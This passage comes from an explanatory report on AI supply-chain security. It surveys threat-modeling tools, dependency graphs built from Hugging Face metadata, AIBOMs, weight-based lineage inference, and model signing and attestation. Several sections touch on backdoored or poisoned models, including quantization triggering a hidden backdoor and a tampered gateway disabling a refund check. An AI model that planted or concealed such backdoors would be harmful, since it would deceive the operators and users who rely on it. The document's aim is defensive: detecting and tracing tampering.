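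| Contributor to the public dataset who is not a customer | Can contribute | No capability | Not possible alone |

The last two people could carry out the attack together, or the contributor could become a customer. The published matching procedure accepts any capability on the list for any requirement, so it would report the attack as possible even if no single person had both of the capabilities needed. That is a sensible default for a public service, but engineers who want to know what one attacker could do have to run the comparison separately for that attacker. The researchers do ask them to record different attackers' capabilities separately.

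Unlike the MulVAL extension, this method can represent outside suppliers, because its capability list includes assumptions about components the company downloads. One worked example is an agent that writes Rust programs. An attacker publishes a malicious package under the name of one of the company's internal packages, much as someone did with torchtriton. The attacker must know the internal name, get it into the project's list of dependencies without a specified source, and have the agent build the program.

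When researchers discover a new attack, someone adds its requirements to the list once, and every company can compare them with the capabilities it has already recorded, without analysing the whole product again. But the comparison gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish an attack that takes an afternoon from one that takes a year. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate the method on two systems but don't test whether engineers who use it find more threats. They were also still building the list of attacks.

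### A tool tested on seven people

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tool, ThreatFinderAI, and reports a small user test of it. The user draws the system from a set of 72 ready-made symbols for components such as training data or a model. The tool looks up each component in public catalogues of attacks on AI and suggests threats and defences, and the user decides which ones apply.

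Four specialists first examined a real platform for sharing and analysing clinical data and found 44 threats without using ThreatFinderAI. Seven people with no knowledge of cybersecurity then modelled the same platform with the tool. The specialists judged that four of the seven found all the relevant threats. Two of the four had degrees in data science, one had studied software systems, and one was a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI. Users rated the tool's ease of use between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of 62.

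It is encouraging that a pharmacist could do this, but the tool made the task easier. Its catalogue of 96 threats already contained all 44 that the specialists had found, so users had to recognise threats rather than think of them. They also had to discard irrelevant suggestions, and the study does not report how many they wrongly kept. No comparison group did the same task with a plain list of threats.

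ThreatFinderAI can identify threats without probabilities, but it needs them to estimate losses. In one case study, a law firm was considering using a language model to draft letters. One risk was a legal dispute over copyrighted text, estimated to happen at most once in ten years and to cost 200,000 to 300,000 Swiss francs, with 95% confidence in each range. After 100,000 simulated runs, the tool reported a pessimistic loss of 582,141 francs, meaning the firm had a one-in-five chance of losing more.

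That result doesn't fit the estimates. The firm would lose more than 300,000 francs only if it had a second dispute or if a single dispute cost more than expected. At 95% confidence, each has a chance of at most 5%, so the chance of losing more than 300,000 francs is at most 10%. In this case, the guess reflects what the expert believed better than the chart of simulated losses does, even though the chart looks more rigorous.

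### Scoring the evidence in a repository

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) object in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* that the expert weights behind the MulVAL extension's severity scores are subjective, so two organisations might score the same system differently. In their own method, an assessor looks for evidence in files and scores each security measure from 0 to 3. For limits on how many queries a user may send, a service scores 0 if it has no limit, 1 if the limit is fixed, 2 if each customer has a separate limit, and 3 if the limit adapts to behaviour.

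The program combines the scores for individual measures using fixed rules. A defence that requires several measures gets the lowest of their scores, so one that requires both pinned package versions (3) and published fingerprints (1) scores 1. If the measures can replace one another, the defence gets the highest score. The program then rates how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3. A technique gets the worst rating, 3, if any defence that is essential against it scores 0. Huang and colleagues used a program to prove that improving a measure can never make an attack look more feasible, a basic property that a hand-made scoring sheet could easily lack.

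They assessed five open-source AI projects against 54 attack techniques, then recalculated the results as if each project had perfected up to eight general security measures, such as listing its components and scanning for flaws. After the recalculation, nine techniques in each project had the lowest feasibility rating, up from two or none. But every project still had techniques with the highest rating. KServe, which runs models for users, had 19 both before and after, because these measures did not make attacks less feasible where a specific defence was missing.

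They also implemented two of these improvements in copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic list of components and a code scanner. In each project, one technique out of 54 moved down by one level.

The rules always give the same result for the same scores, but people assign the scores. When two assessors scored 15 measures in each of two projects, they agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores and were within one level on 29. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to affect the results much. But in 7 of the 12 disagreements in their table, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. A 0 for an essential defence triggers the worst rating, so a one-level difference can decide whether a technique gets that rating or the next one down.

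The method also counts anything the assessor cannot find as missing, so a company scores 0 for an excellent emergency plan that it keeps in a private folder. Because the method rates each technique separately, it can't show that one feasible attack enables another, which a path through an attack graph does show.

### Downstream reach and single points of failure

Some useful measures need only the arrows of the dependency graph. The simplest is the number of components downstream of a node. By this measure, the flaw in the transformers library that Hu and colleagues traced to 1,336 packages deserves attention before one that reaches three packages.

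Counting the nodes that a component can reach is less helpful within a single small system. If each of the support assistant's components has one node, the gateway package reaches five others: the query, the answer, the log, the ticket archive and the fine-tuned model. The base model reaches four, and so does a customer's query, which passes through the answer and the log into the archive and the next model. Yet the base model's developer can determine most of the assistant's behaviour, while one query normally changes very little. Engineers therefore have to consider what an attacker could do at each node as well as how many nodes they could affect.

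Reach matters more when many organisations share a supplier, which then poses the same problem as the hub account on a larger scale. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulates 60 AI suppliers serving 220 banks. The median supplier serves 32 banks and the largest serves 194. If the largest supplier has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 1% chance that all 194 banks are in trouble at once, which would be practically impossible if each bank had a 1% chance of trouble for unrelated reasons.

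The figures don't measure how concentrated the real market is, because Leytes, who works for a supplier of such software, generated the network with a formula that favours large suppliers. Leytes warns that none of the results are forecasts for real institutions.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone is enough to cause the harm. If the company has only one gateway, the assistant stops when the gateway does. Attack graphs have a related kind of node that every route to the harm passes through. Engineers find these nodes by deleting a node and checking whether any route from the attacker to the harm remains. If none does, every route went through that node. In the hub account example, deleting the account removes both routes. Protecting the account with a stronger login would therefore help more than checking the dataset, which would leave the route through the base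 model open.

The support assistant has no such node among its suppliers, because an attacker who fails with the base model can try the gateway or a carefully worded query. But every route to a false refund ends with the company paying out money, so checking each refund against the order just before payment covers all of them, including routes nobody has thought of. This check, already a safeguard against backdoors, has to run outside the gateway and without its packages. Otherwise, a single malicious release of the gateway or one of its packages could both approve a false refund and switch off the check.

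## Building the graph automatically

The attack paths and scores above all depend on arrows that someone has already drawn. Engineers can draw the support assistant's arrows by hand because it has only eleven components. That doesn't work for a company with hundreds of services, or for anyone who wants to find every model on a hub that derives from a suspect one. Programs can instead collect many of the arrows from package lists, source code, the descriptions that people upload with their models, and records of training runs. Where no record exists, programs can sometimes infer a dependency from the models themselves.

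A program can miss a real edge or draw a false one. If a hub uses the graph to warn about a tampered dataset, a missing edge may leave a bad model in service, while a false edge only wastes some of an engineer's time. If a developer uses the graph to accuse a competitor of copying a model, a false edge does more harm than a missing one.

### Package manifests and lockfiles

Edges between packages are the easiest to collect. The company's lockfile lists the exact versions, but some lockfiles don't record which package depends on which, so a program also has to read the manifests.

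These edges are fairly reliable because a program crashes on a clean machine if its manifest leaves out a necessary package, and somebody then corrects the list. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that model hubs have no such automatic check. Uploaders type in much of the information about a model by hand, and the model runs just as well if the entry for its parent is blank or false.

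Manifests omit whatever the package manager doesn't install. That includes a security scanner like Trivy, code that an engineer copied from another project, and usually the models and datasets. For the support assistant, the lockfile gives the edge between the training library and the package it needs. It also shows that the gateway package is present, but not that every answer passes through the gateway.

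### Source code that names models

Python programs often load a model from Hugging Face with a line like this:

```
AutoModel.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")
```

The text in quotation marks is the model's name, so a program that reads the code can draw an edge from that model to the software. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* built its graph this way. It started with 363 code patterns that indicate the use of 23 Python libraries, and in February 2025 searched for them in public GitHub repositories with at least five stars, which users give to show interest.

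A plain text search also finds comments, and code that imports a library without loading a model. The researchers therefore used a program to split each file into statements and look for actual calls. It also traced names through variables, as Nguyen and colleagues did for the flagged models.

The researchers then searched the hub for every name. Of 28,065 repositories that used the libraries, 12,180 could be linked to a model there, and these used 3,988 different models. From each model's page, they followed the tags for base models and training datasets, then the tags on those pages, until they found nothing new. This added 708 datasets.

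In a manual check of 50 links between repositories and models, all 50 were correct. This is good evidence that false edges are rare, although the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The check doesn't measure how many edges are missing. The program reads only Python, and it drops any name it can't work out without running the code. If the support assistant's code takes the name from a settings file, as in `from_pretrained(settings["base_model"])`, the program may miss the model. The company's own engineers can find it by running the assistant and noting which files it opens.

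### What uploaders declare on the hub

In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) collected the descriptions of 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from Hugging Face in July 2024. They drew the graph's edges using the base models and datasets that uploaders had declared in tags.

Uploaders declared a base model for only 15.4% of the models and a dataset for only 9.9%, although nearly all the models must have been trained on one. The resulting graph of models had 761,826 nodes and 126,320 edges, and 83.5% of the nodes had no edge at all. Some of these isolated models were trained from scratch, while others have a parent that the uploader didn't mention, and the graph doesn't show which are which. One version of OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text, had an almost empty model card despite 5.8 million downloads.

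The entries that people did fill in caused further trouble:

| What the researchers found | How many | What it does to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| A base model named without its owner | 16,477 references | The edge may start from the wrong model |
| A base model that they could not find on the hub | 2,501 references | Nobody can trace the model's history further back |
| A dataset that they could not find on the hub | 34,159 references | Nobody can look up the dataset or match it to a warning |
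| A model in the field for datasets | 1,416 cases | It may be a mistake, or the model may have written the training data |
| A model that names itself as its own base | 675 cases | The graph contains a loop |
| A model whose name had changed | 596 models | Older references work only while the hub redirects them |

The first problem is that several models can share a name. "roberta-base" normally means a well-known model from Facebook, but 39 other models on the hub had the same name under different owners. Stalnaker and colleagues assumed that an uploader meant the most popular one. That is usually a good guess, but it would hide the people who had downloaded an imitation, whom an investigator would most need to find after an attack. Hugging Face gives every model a unique identifier, which would solve this, but the researchers saw no uploader use one to name a dependency.

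Where uploaders did declare a model's parents, the chains could be long. The researchers traced 53,151 chains, each running from a model with no declared parent to one with no declared children. The median chain had four models and the longest had 40. One small language model, distilbert-base-uncased, was the declared base of 5,240 others.

Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025), in *HuggingGraph*, looked for missing edges elsewhere on the hub. Some datasets have a field listing the models trained on them, so a program can find the edge even if the model's own page omits it. Other pages on the hub list everything derived from a given model. Where there were no usable tags, they searched the text of the cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". They also drew edges between datasets when one was a subset or a revised version of another.

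Their graph for 30 June 2025 has 462,524 edges and 402,654 nodes. Of those nodes, 334,020 are models, about 19% of the 1.8 million then on the hub. Searching the text can't help much with the other models, because about 550,000 had no information beyond a name and nearly 400,000 more were empty.

Ajibode and colleagues decided not to use the text of model cards, because many cards mention other models only for comparison. A card might say "we also fine-tuned Llama-2 as a baseline", and a simple search would add an edge from Llama-2 to a model that was not built from it. An engineer looking for models that a bad model may have affected may accept such false edges and read the sentence before acting, but publishing them as facts about other people's models would be unwise.

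| Graph | What it contains | Where the edges come from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues | 761,826 models | Declared base models | Undeclared parents |
| Rahman and colleagues | 334,020 models and 68,634 datasets | Declared fields, listing pages and the text of cards | Models with no description |
| *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* | 12,180 repositories, 3,988 models and 708 datasets | Source code, then declared fields | Private code, other programming languages, names set while the program runs |

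Such graphs also go out of date quickly. Between 25 June and 15 July 2025, Rahman and colleagues counted about 3,800 new models a day. They update their graph daily by comparing the hub's list of models and datasets with the previous day's, then collecting information about the differences. This is much faster than rebuilding the graph, but it misses edits to existing models. For example, it would have missed the change when the Mir2k account replaced its chat templates under the same model names.

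### Bills of materials from model cards

Several tools turn a model's page into an AIBOM. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes the name of a Hugging Face model and produces a CycloneDX file. The tool copies the structured fields at the top of the model card, such as the licence, then looks for certain headings in the text below. If the card names datasets, it also fetches their descriptions.

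The headings are a problem because few people follow Hugging Face's template. Of the 10,000 most downloaded models, only 1,118 had a section called "Training Data". Many cards used "Usage" where the template has "Uses". The researchers reviewed the common alternatives by hand and configured the tool to treat equivalent headings as the same.

ALOHA was tested on 312 models, chosen at random from the 1,643 with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. On average, it filled 60.74% of the 12 fields examined. Every AIBOM listed an author and 91% listed a licence, but only 28.21% listed a dataset. Two of the 312 included information about environmental impact.

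A better program would not have helped much. The researchers read by hand the cards of the 224 models for which ALOHA found no dataset. Of these cards, 194 gave no information about datasets, and the other 30 gave it in a section where ALOHA didn't look. A program that read every card perfectly would have raised the share of models with a dataset from 28% to 38% (118 of 312). Across all fields, 77.62% of the gaps existed because nobody had written the information down.

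An empty field is also easy to misread. ALOHA's AIBOM for the language model bitnet_b1_58-3B has an empty list of datasets because the model card declares none, but the developers may still have used some. The tool puts a declared base model in a list of miscellaneous properties, next to the library name, so a program that follows only CycloneDX's dependency links would miss it.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, using a generator from the software security organisation OWASP. The generator also produces CycloneDX files and scores each one out of 100 for completeness. The score covers five categories: required fields, information about the AIBOM itself, the model's identity and licence, the contents of the model card, and links to outside sources.

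The researchers started with 2,942,466 models and generated AIBOMs for the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. The AIBOMs had all the required fields, but often lacked useful descriptions and fields about the model's limitations, safety risks and intended use.

The perfect result for required fields isn't very informative, because these are the minimum that CycloneDX needs to identify a model. A generator can fill in the format's version or a serial number without any information about how the model was trained. The score also measures only whether a field has content, so a card that names the wrong base model can score as well as one that names the right one. The 97% of models that the researchers left out probably have worse documentation, since earlier studies that Stalnaker and colleagues cite found more gaps for less popular models.

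### Recording the inputs during training

A company that trains its own model can record the inputs as the training program reads them, rather than reconstruct them afterwards. D'Avino and colleagues mention two existing tools, DVC and MLflow, that produce something close to an AIBOM in this way. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a platform on which engineers can't train a model without producing this record.

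The platform works as follows:

1. The engineer sends it a starting model, a dataset and settings, but can't run any other code on it.
2. A worker program copies these into an isolated environment and trains the model there.
3. The worker notes the settings, the software environment and the resources used.
4. It calculates a fingerprint of each input and output file, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.
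5. It writes the fingerprints into a signed record and generates an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format.

With such a record, the support assistant's engineers could have calculated the fingerprint of the tampered file and searched the records for it, instead of having to work out which copy of the public dataset went into the second version of the model.

Vandendriessche and colleagues measured how long it takes to generate an AIBOM on a computer with a consumer graphics card. With five passes through the dataset, training took 13.1 seconds and the AIBOM another 0.39 seconds, or 2.9% of the total. With 100 passes, training took 230.8 seconds and the AIBOM 0.38 seconds, or 0.2%. The AIBOM time hardly changes because extra passes don't make the files larger. Larger files would take longer, but at 500 megabytes per second, a program can fingerprint a 16-gigabyte checkpoint in 32 seconds, which is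 little compared with hours of fine-tuning.

The restrictions on engineers are a bigger drawback. The platform is a prototype that supports only classification and numerical prediction, on tables and images, with TensorFlow, so the company could not fine-tune its assistant on it. Vandendriessche and colleagues argue against simply letting engineers run their own training scripts, because a script could falsify the record.

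A company that trusts its own engineers can record its dependencies by adding a few lines to its training script that save the fingerprints of the input files and the versions of all installed packages. This would miss an input that the script's author forgot about, such as a second dataset that the training library downloads automatically.

Neither kind of record covers anything further upstream. AIBoMGen covers a single training job and leaves linking several AIBOMs into a full lineage for future work. Even a complete record doesn't show whether the inputs were good. If someone trains a model on poisoned data in a valid format, the platform will record the poisoned file's fingerprint correctly and give no warning.

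### Clues in configuration files

When neither a tag nor a training record names the parent, a language model's configuration file may still name it. The file often has a field called `_name_or_path`, which can hold the name of the model the developer started from. Using this field and the tags on the model cards, Ajibode and colleagues found an entry for 93.46% of 317,133 language models.

Many of these entries are useless. One model's file lists its origin as `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x`, a temporary folder on the uploader's computer. After the researchers discarded every entry they could not match to a model in their collection, they had 150,951 parent-child pairs.

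They then built a program called SemFin, which fills in missing details by predicting five properties of a model, including its licence and the method used to derive it from its parent, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantization. The method matters to an engineer because it affects what the model inherits. Quantization, for example, can activate a hidden backdoor. Although they describe SemFin as a way to reconstruct lineage, it does not identify unknown parents.

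SemFin makes its predictions from the tags and the names of the settings in the configuration file. Quantized models, for instance, often have a setting called `quantization_config.bits` that their parents lack. On 16,579 models kept out of training, SemFin predicted the method correctly 83.2% of the time and the licence 74.2% of the time. Two older approaches copy the answer from related models, and the better of them got the method right in 68.0% of the cases where it gave an answer.

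The figure for methods is probably too favourable. The researchers got the correct answers for their test by searching configuration files, tags and names for keywords such as "4bit", and SemFin made its predictions from some of the same files and tags. The researchers removed words that exactly matched an answer but left related clues. The test therefore partly measures how well SemFin reproduces a keyword search. SemFin may do worse on models without such keywords, which are the models it is needed for.

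Errors also add up along a chain. If each prediction has an 83.2% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three steps in a chain are right is:

0.832 × 0.832 × 0.832 = 0.58

### Comparing weights to find an unknown parent

To find a parent that nobody has named, a program has to compare the models themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a child's weights remain close to its parent's. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights a and b, the program multiplies each weight in a by the corresponding one in b, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

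similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a. The result is 1 if the lists are the same apart from scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The report on *modelDNA* gives a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, and a quantized copy of it, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

Downloading thousands of models in full would be slow, so modelDNA takes samples. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each table it samples, always at the same positions, so that it can compare any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. modelDNA combines cosine similarity with three other comparisons, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, because some of these still work after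 heavier training.

The developers of modelDNA tested it on 15 models from Hugging Face, with eight possible parents for each. They identified the true parents from the publishers' documentation. The true parent was among the eight in 13 cases, and modelDNA ranked it first in all of them. It reported none of the 107 false pairs as a match. These results are excellent, but the test was small. A tool that misses one parent in five could still find 13 out of 13 with some luck, and one with a false alarm rate of up to about 3% could plausibly report no false matches in 107 pairs.

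A similarity score between two models means little unless we know how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that one pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's.

modelDNA's developers regard a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool could make. It therefore reports a match only when it calculates a probability of at least 90%, and calls anything from 50% to 90% inconclusive. The support assistant's engineers might choose a lower limit. If a base model has a 60% chance of descending from one with a known backdoor, that is reason enough to ask its developer.

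modelDNA can find only parents that are in its database, which covers 37 foundation models. If someone fine-tuned Mistral and a second person fine-tuned the result, modelDNA could trace the final model to Mistral but not to the intermediate model, whose creator might have added a backdoor. Closely related candidates can also match equally well. This happened with one fine-tuned model and two versions of Mistral, so modelDNA could not identify which was the parent.

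Some methods find that two models are related without showing which came first. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, observe that networks of a common type develop similar patterns during training even if they share no ancestor. Their method removes these shared patterns before comparing the rest. In tests on small networks and GPT-2 models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The method also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 checkpoints, three as related and seven as unrelated. But the score is the same in both directions, so the resulting edge in the graph has no direction. Upload dates can suggest one, though a company may publish a fine-tuned model before its parent or never publish the parent at all.

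### Merged and distilled models

A merged model resembles several parents at once. Since merging is mostly a matter of averaging, modelDNA can often work backwards to the proportions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are samples from the two parents, y is the sample from the merged model, and α is the second parent's share:

y = (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂

Subtracting x₁ from both sides gives:

y − x₁ = α(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose three weights are 0.50, 0.20 and −0.30 in the first parent, 0.60, 0.10 and −0.30 in the second, and 0.53, 0.17 and −0.30 in the merged model. The first two weights have each moved 0.03 of the 0.10 that separates the parents, so α is 0.3. Real merging methods don't follow the formula perfectly, so the program looks for the α that best fits about 500,000 sampled weights. For one model whose maker had published the recipe, the calculated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones.

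It is harder to tell whether a model is a merge at all, because adding a second parent to the formula nearly always improves the fit a little. modelDNA measures how much of the remaining error the second parent removes, on a scale where an exact merge scores close to 1. A merge that was later fine-tuned scores around 0.4, while a fine-tuned model that isn't a merge can score around 0.25. The tool sets its threshold at 0.30, which leaves little room for error. It rejects merges that change the number of layers, for instance by stacking some layers of one model on top of another's.

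Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student inherits no weights from the teacher, so comparing weights can't identify the teacher. Thakur and Khoury's method groups distilled models with unrelated ones. That is correct for tracing weights, but the dependency graph will be missing the edge from the teacher. Comparing weights can't identify the training datasets either.

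Other methods compare models' outputs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* presents two that need only the probabilities each model gives to the tokens in a set of texts. A model usually gives higher probabilities to texts it was trained on, and models fine-tuned from it keep some of this increase. The methods compare these probabilities to work out which model was fine-tuned from which. In tests on 25 family trees of models, one of the two methods, TRACE-Edge, recovered the history better than every other method compared when the models had not been trained on the test texts.

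This could help with a remote model whose weights are secret, if the supplier reveals the probabilities, but not with merged models, which don't fit into a tree. Some earlier methods need the dataset used for fine-tuning. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) objects that someone who has copied a model is unlikely to hand over that dataset.

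### The support assistant's graph

The company's engineers can now build the graph by reading the lockfile, adding a record to the training script, fetching the tags of the base model and the public dataset, and comparing the base model's weights with those of well-known models.

The engineers then have to recognise when different names refer to the same component. The base model may be `/models/base` in the settings file, an owner and a name on the hub, and a fingerprint in the training record. If they treat these as three nodes, they will not be able to trace a warning about the model on the hub to the assistant. They can join the nodes by calculating the fingerprint of the file on the hub and comparing it with the one in the training record.

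In the table below, an edge is "automatic" if a program can read it from a lockfile or from a record made while the system runs. It is "automatic with errors" if the program relies on what third parties declared or infers the edge. The last four rows list edges that the earlier diagrams left out.

| Edge | Where it comes from | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Package that the training library needs → training library | Manifest and lockfile | Automatic |
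| Public dataset, ticket archive, base model, tokenizer and configuration files → fine-tuned model | Training record | Automatic |
| Training library → fine-tuned model | Training record, including package versions | Automatic |
| User query and fine-tuned model → answer | Conversation log, if it includes the model's version | Automatic |
| User query and answer → conversation log | The log itself | Automatic |
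| Gateway package → user query, answer and conversation log | An engineer who knows what passes through the gateway | Human only |
| Conversation log → ticket archive | A note by the engineer who copied the conversations | Human only |
| Public dataset → base model | Tags and text on the base model's page | Automatic with errors |
| Older model → base model | Tags, the configuration file and a comparison of weights | Automatic with errors |
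| Teacher model → base model | The base model's developer | Human only |
| Test conversations → version in service | The company's release procedure | Human only |

The engineers can automate one of the human-only edges by having a script copy the conversations and save the date and fingerprint of each batch. Someone still has to write down the others, along with couplings that no manifest declares, such as the one between a prompt template and the form of the model's answers. Nothing breaks when these entries are wrong, so they go out of date without anyone noticing. The engineers should therefore put a name and a date on each entry and review them all before every release.

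The graph needs a way to mark edges with errors as unknown. If the base model's page names no datasets, the program should record the model's training data as unknown, not as an empty list. When the hub then warns about the public dataset, a search returns the versions of the assistant that the company trained on the tampered copy. It also returns the base model as another route by which the tampered data may have reached the assistant, with the developer's address for inquiries.

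## Checking that a component is what the graph says it is

A complete dependency graph may still be wrong about the file on the company's disk. Suppose the node for the support assistant's base model lists the developer, the training datasets and an engineer's approval. The company is relying on three separate claims: that this is the file the developer published, that the developer made it in the stated way from the listed datasets, and that it is safe to use. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. An honest developer can publish a model under their own name, with an accurate list of its training data, without knowing that training on that data introduced a backdoor.

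### Hashes

The fingerprints that engineers record for files are digests, which a cryptographic hash function computes from the files' contents. According to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a good hash function makes it extremely hard both to find two inputs with the same digest and to work back from a digest to an input.

Many common hash functions read a file in order and combine each block with the result so far, so a computer can't spread the work over many processors. A Merkle tree avoids this because the program splits the file into blocks, hashes each one separately, then hashes the digests in pairs until only one is left. If one block out of 1,024 changes, the program has to recompute 11 digests instead of all 2,047.

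Lattice hashing adds the blocks' digests and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Suppose that number is 100 and three blocks have the digests 37, 85 and 46. Their sum is 168, so the dataset's digest is 68. To remove the second block, the publisher subtracts 85 from 68, which gives −17, and adds 100 to get 83. This matches the sum of the remaining digests, 37 and 46, but the publisher didn't have to read those blocks again. Real digests are much longer, and each one includes the block's position, because a sum doesn't depend on order.

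A digest helps only if it reaches the user by a route the attacker doesn't control. If the hub displays it beside the file, someone who can replace the file can probably replace the digest as well.

### Signatures

A developer can solve this with a pair of keys. The private key, which the developer keeps secret, produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for signing models in this way:

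1. The developer's program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the names and digests in a manifest.
2. It puts the manifest into a statement with a standard layout and signs the statement with the private key.
3. It wraps the statement and signature together, adds the certificate or public key needed for checking, and saves the result as a separate file.
4. The user's program hashes the downloaded files, compares the digests with the manifest, and checks the signature with the public key.

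The format can use Sigstore, a signing service that ties each signature to an account the developer already has, such as an email login, and records it in a public log. If someone takes over that account and signs a fake model, the developer can find the entry in the log, though possibly after people have downloaded the model.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. The imitation of an OpenAI model that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May could have carried a valid signature from the account that uploaded it. An account's name is not enough to identify its owner either. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can re-register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account.

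Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues argue in *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* that models need the protection software packages already have. They diagram eight points at which an attacker can interfere with a package, then draw nearly the same diagram for models, with training in place of building and a model hub in place of the package registry. They say that researchers have studied tampered training data extensively, but that attackers have many other options.

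Signing addresses the later points on the diagram, such as a modified upload or a compromised hub. It does nothing about an unauthorised change to the training code, a compromised dependency or a compromised training process, because the developer would still sign the resulting model. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore call it "a first step".

They also propose cryptographic proofs that a record was or was not in a model's training data. For example, the developer could hash 10,000 dialogues into a Merkle tree and publish only the top digest. To prove that one dialogue is in the tree, the developer shows it with the 14 digests needed to compute the path to the top. To be able to prove that a dialogue is absent, the developer sorts the dialogues by digest before building the tree, then shows the two neighbours it would fall between. The support assistant's engineers could then ask whether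 the tampered records were in the base model's training data, and the developer could answer without releasing the rest. But the proof covers only the dataset in the tree, so the engineers would still have to trust that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else.

### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a component. For the third version of the assistant's model, it might contain this:

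```
output:     fine-tuned model, version 3     digest 7c1e...
inputs:     base model, new release         digest 90ab...
            public dataset, June copy       digest 3f22...
            ticket archive, June            digest e805...
program:    training library                digest 51d9...
signed by:  the company's training server
```

Each input is an edge in the dependency graph. If the base model's developer also published an attestation, its output digest would match the base model's digest here, and a program could join the two records into a longer chain.

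The signature proves only that the training server signed this list, not that the list is true. AIBoMGen, the training platform that writes such records itself, reduces the risk of a false list by not letting engineers run their own code. Even an accurate record can describe an attack, as with the LiteLLM release that the legitimate build system signed in October.

| Check | Is it the published file? | Was it made as stated? | Is it safe? |
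|---|---|---|---|
| Compare its digest with the supplier's | Yes, if the digest came by a separate route | No evidence | No evidence |
| Verify the supplier's signature | Yes, if the private key is still secret | No evidence | No evidence |
| Verify an attestation | Yes, if the supplier signed it | Only as far as the signer is reliable | No evidence |
| Repeat the step that made it | No evidence about who published it | Yes, if the step always gives the same result | No evidence |
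| Scan and test it | No evidence | Little evidence | Finds some dangers but can't exclude a backdoor |

The first four checks can still indirectly make a component safer to use. If a trusted laboratory tests a model and publishes the model's digest with the results, the company can confirm that its copy matches the one the laboratory tested.

### Checking a model every time it loads

Companies usually verify a file when they download it, if at all, but an employee can alter it later. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models, and conclude that a system should ideally check a model before every use.

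Checking a model with ordinary tools is slow. GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes 34 seconds to save and up to another 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. These tools also require the model to be in the computer's main memory, but some systems load it directly from storage into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU).

Sentry computes the hashes on the GPU, using Merkle trees and lattice hashing to divide the work among the GPU's many small processors. The model's developer uses Sentry to sign the hashes. A user's copy of Sentry recomputes them as the model loads into GPU memory and checks them against the signed ones. Sentry can also hash each layer of the network separately, so engineers who fine-tune only the last few layers can show that the others still match the original.

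For datasets, Sentry attaches a digest to every example, because training programs shuffle the examples and may mix several publishers' data in one batch.

Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as a CPU-based baseline for models and up to 180 times as fast for datasets. A 269-fold speedup would cut 26 seconds of hashing to about a tenth of a second. These are the best results, and the gains may be smaller for other models, but even a tenfold speedup would make it practical for a service that restarts once a day to check its model at every start.

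Sentry is designed to detect tampering on the hub, in transit and on the user's own disk. It assumes that the developer's machine is secure during signing and the user's machine is secure during verification. If malicious code in a training library altered the weights, the developer would sign the altered weights and Sentry would accept them.

### Can anyone check a training run?

Package users have a way to check how a developer made a program without taking anyone's word for it. They build it again from the source code and compare the digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux system, came out identical when rebuilt. The argument that models can't have this protection has four steps:

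1. To check how someone made a file without trusting them, a person has to repeat the work and compare the results.
2. Two honest training runs with the same inputs generally produce different weights, and so different digests.
3. A mismatch is therefore to be expected whether the developer was honest or not, and proves nothing.
4. Nobody can check the record independently, so everything depends on whether the signer is trustworthy.

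The second step is true of most training, but not all. Engineers can often make a small fine-tuning run repeat exactly by using the same chips and software, fixed random numbers, and slower routines that always add in the same order. For a large base model, the main obstacle is money. Even if pre-training were repeatable, no customer would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to check a supplier's record.

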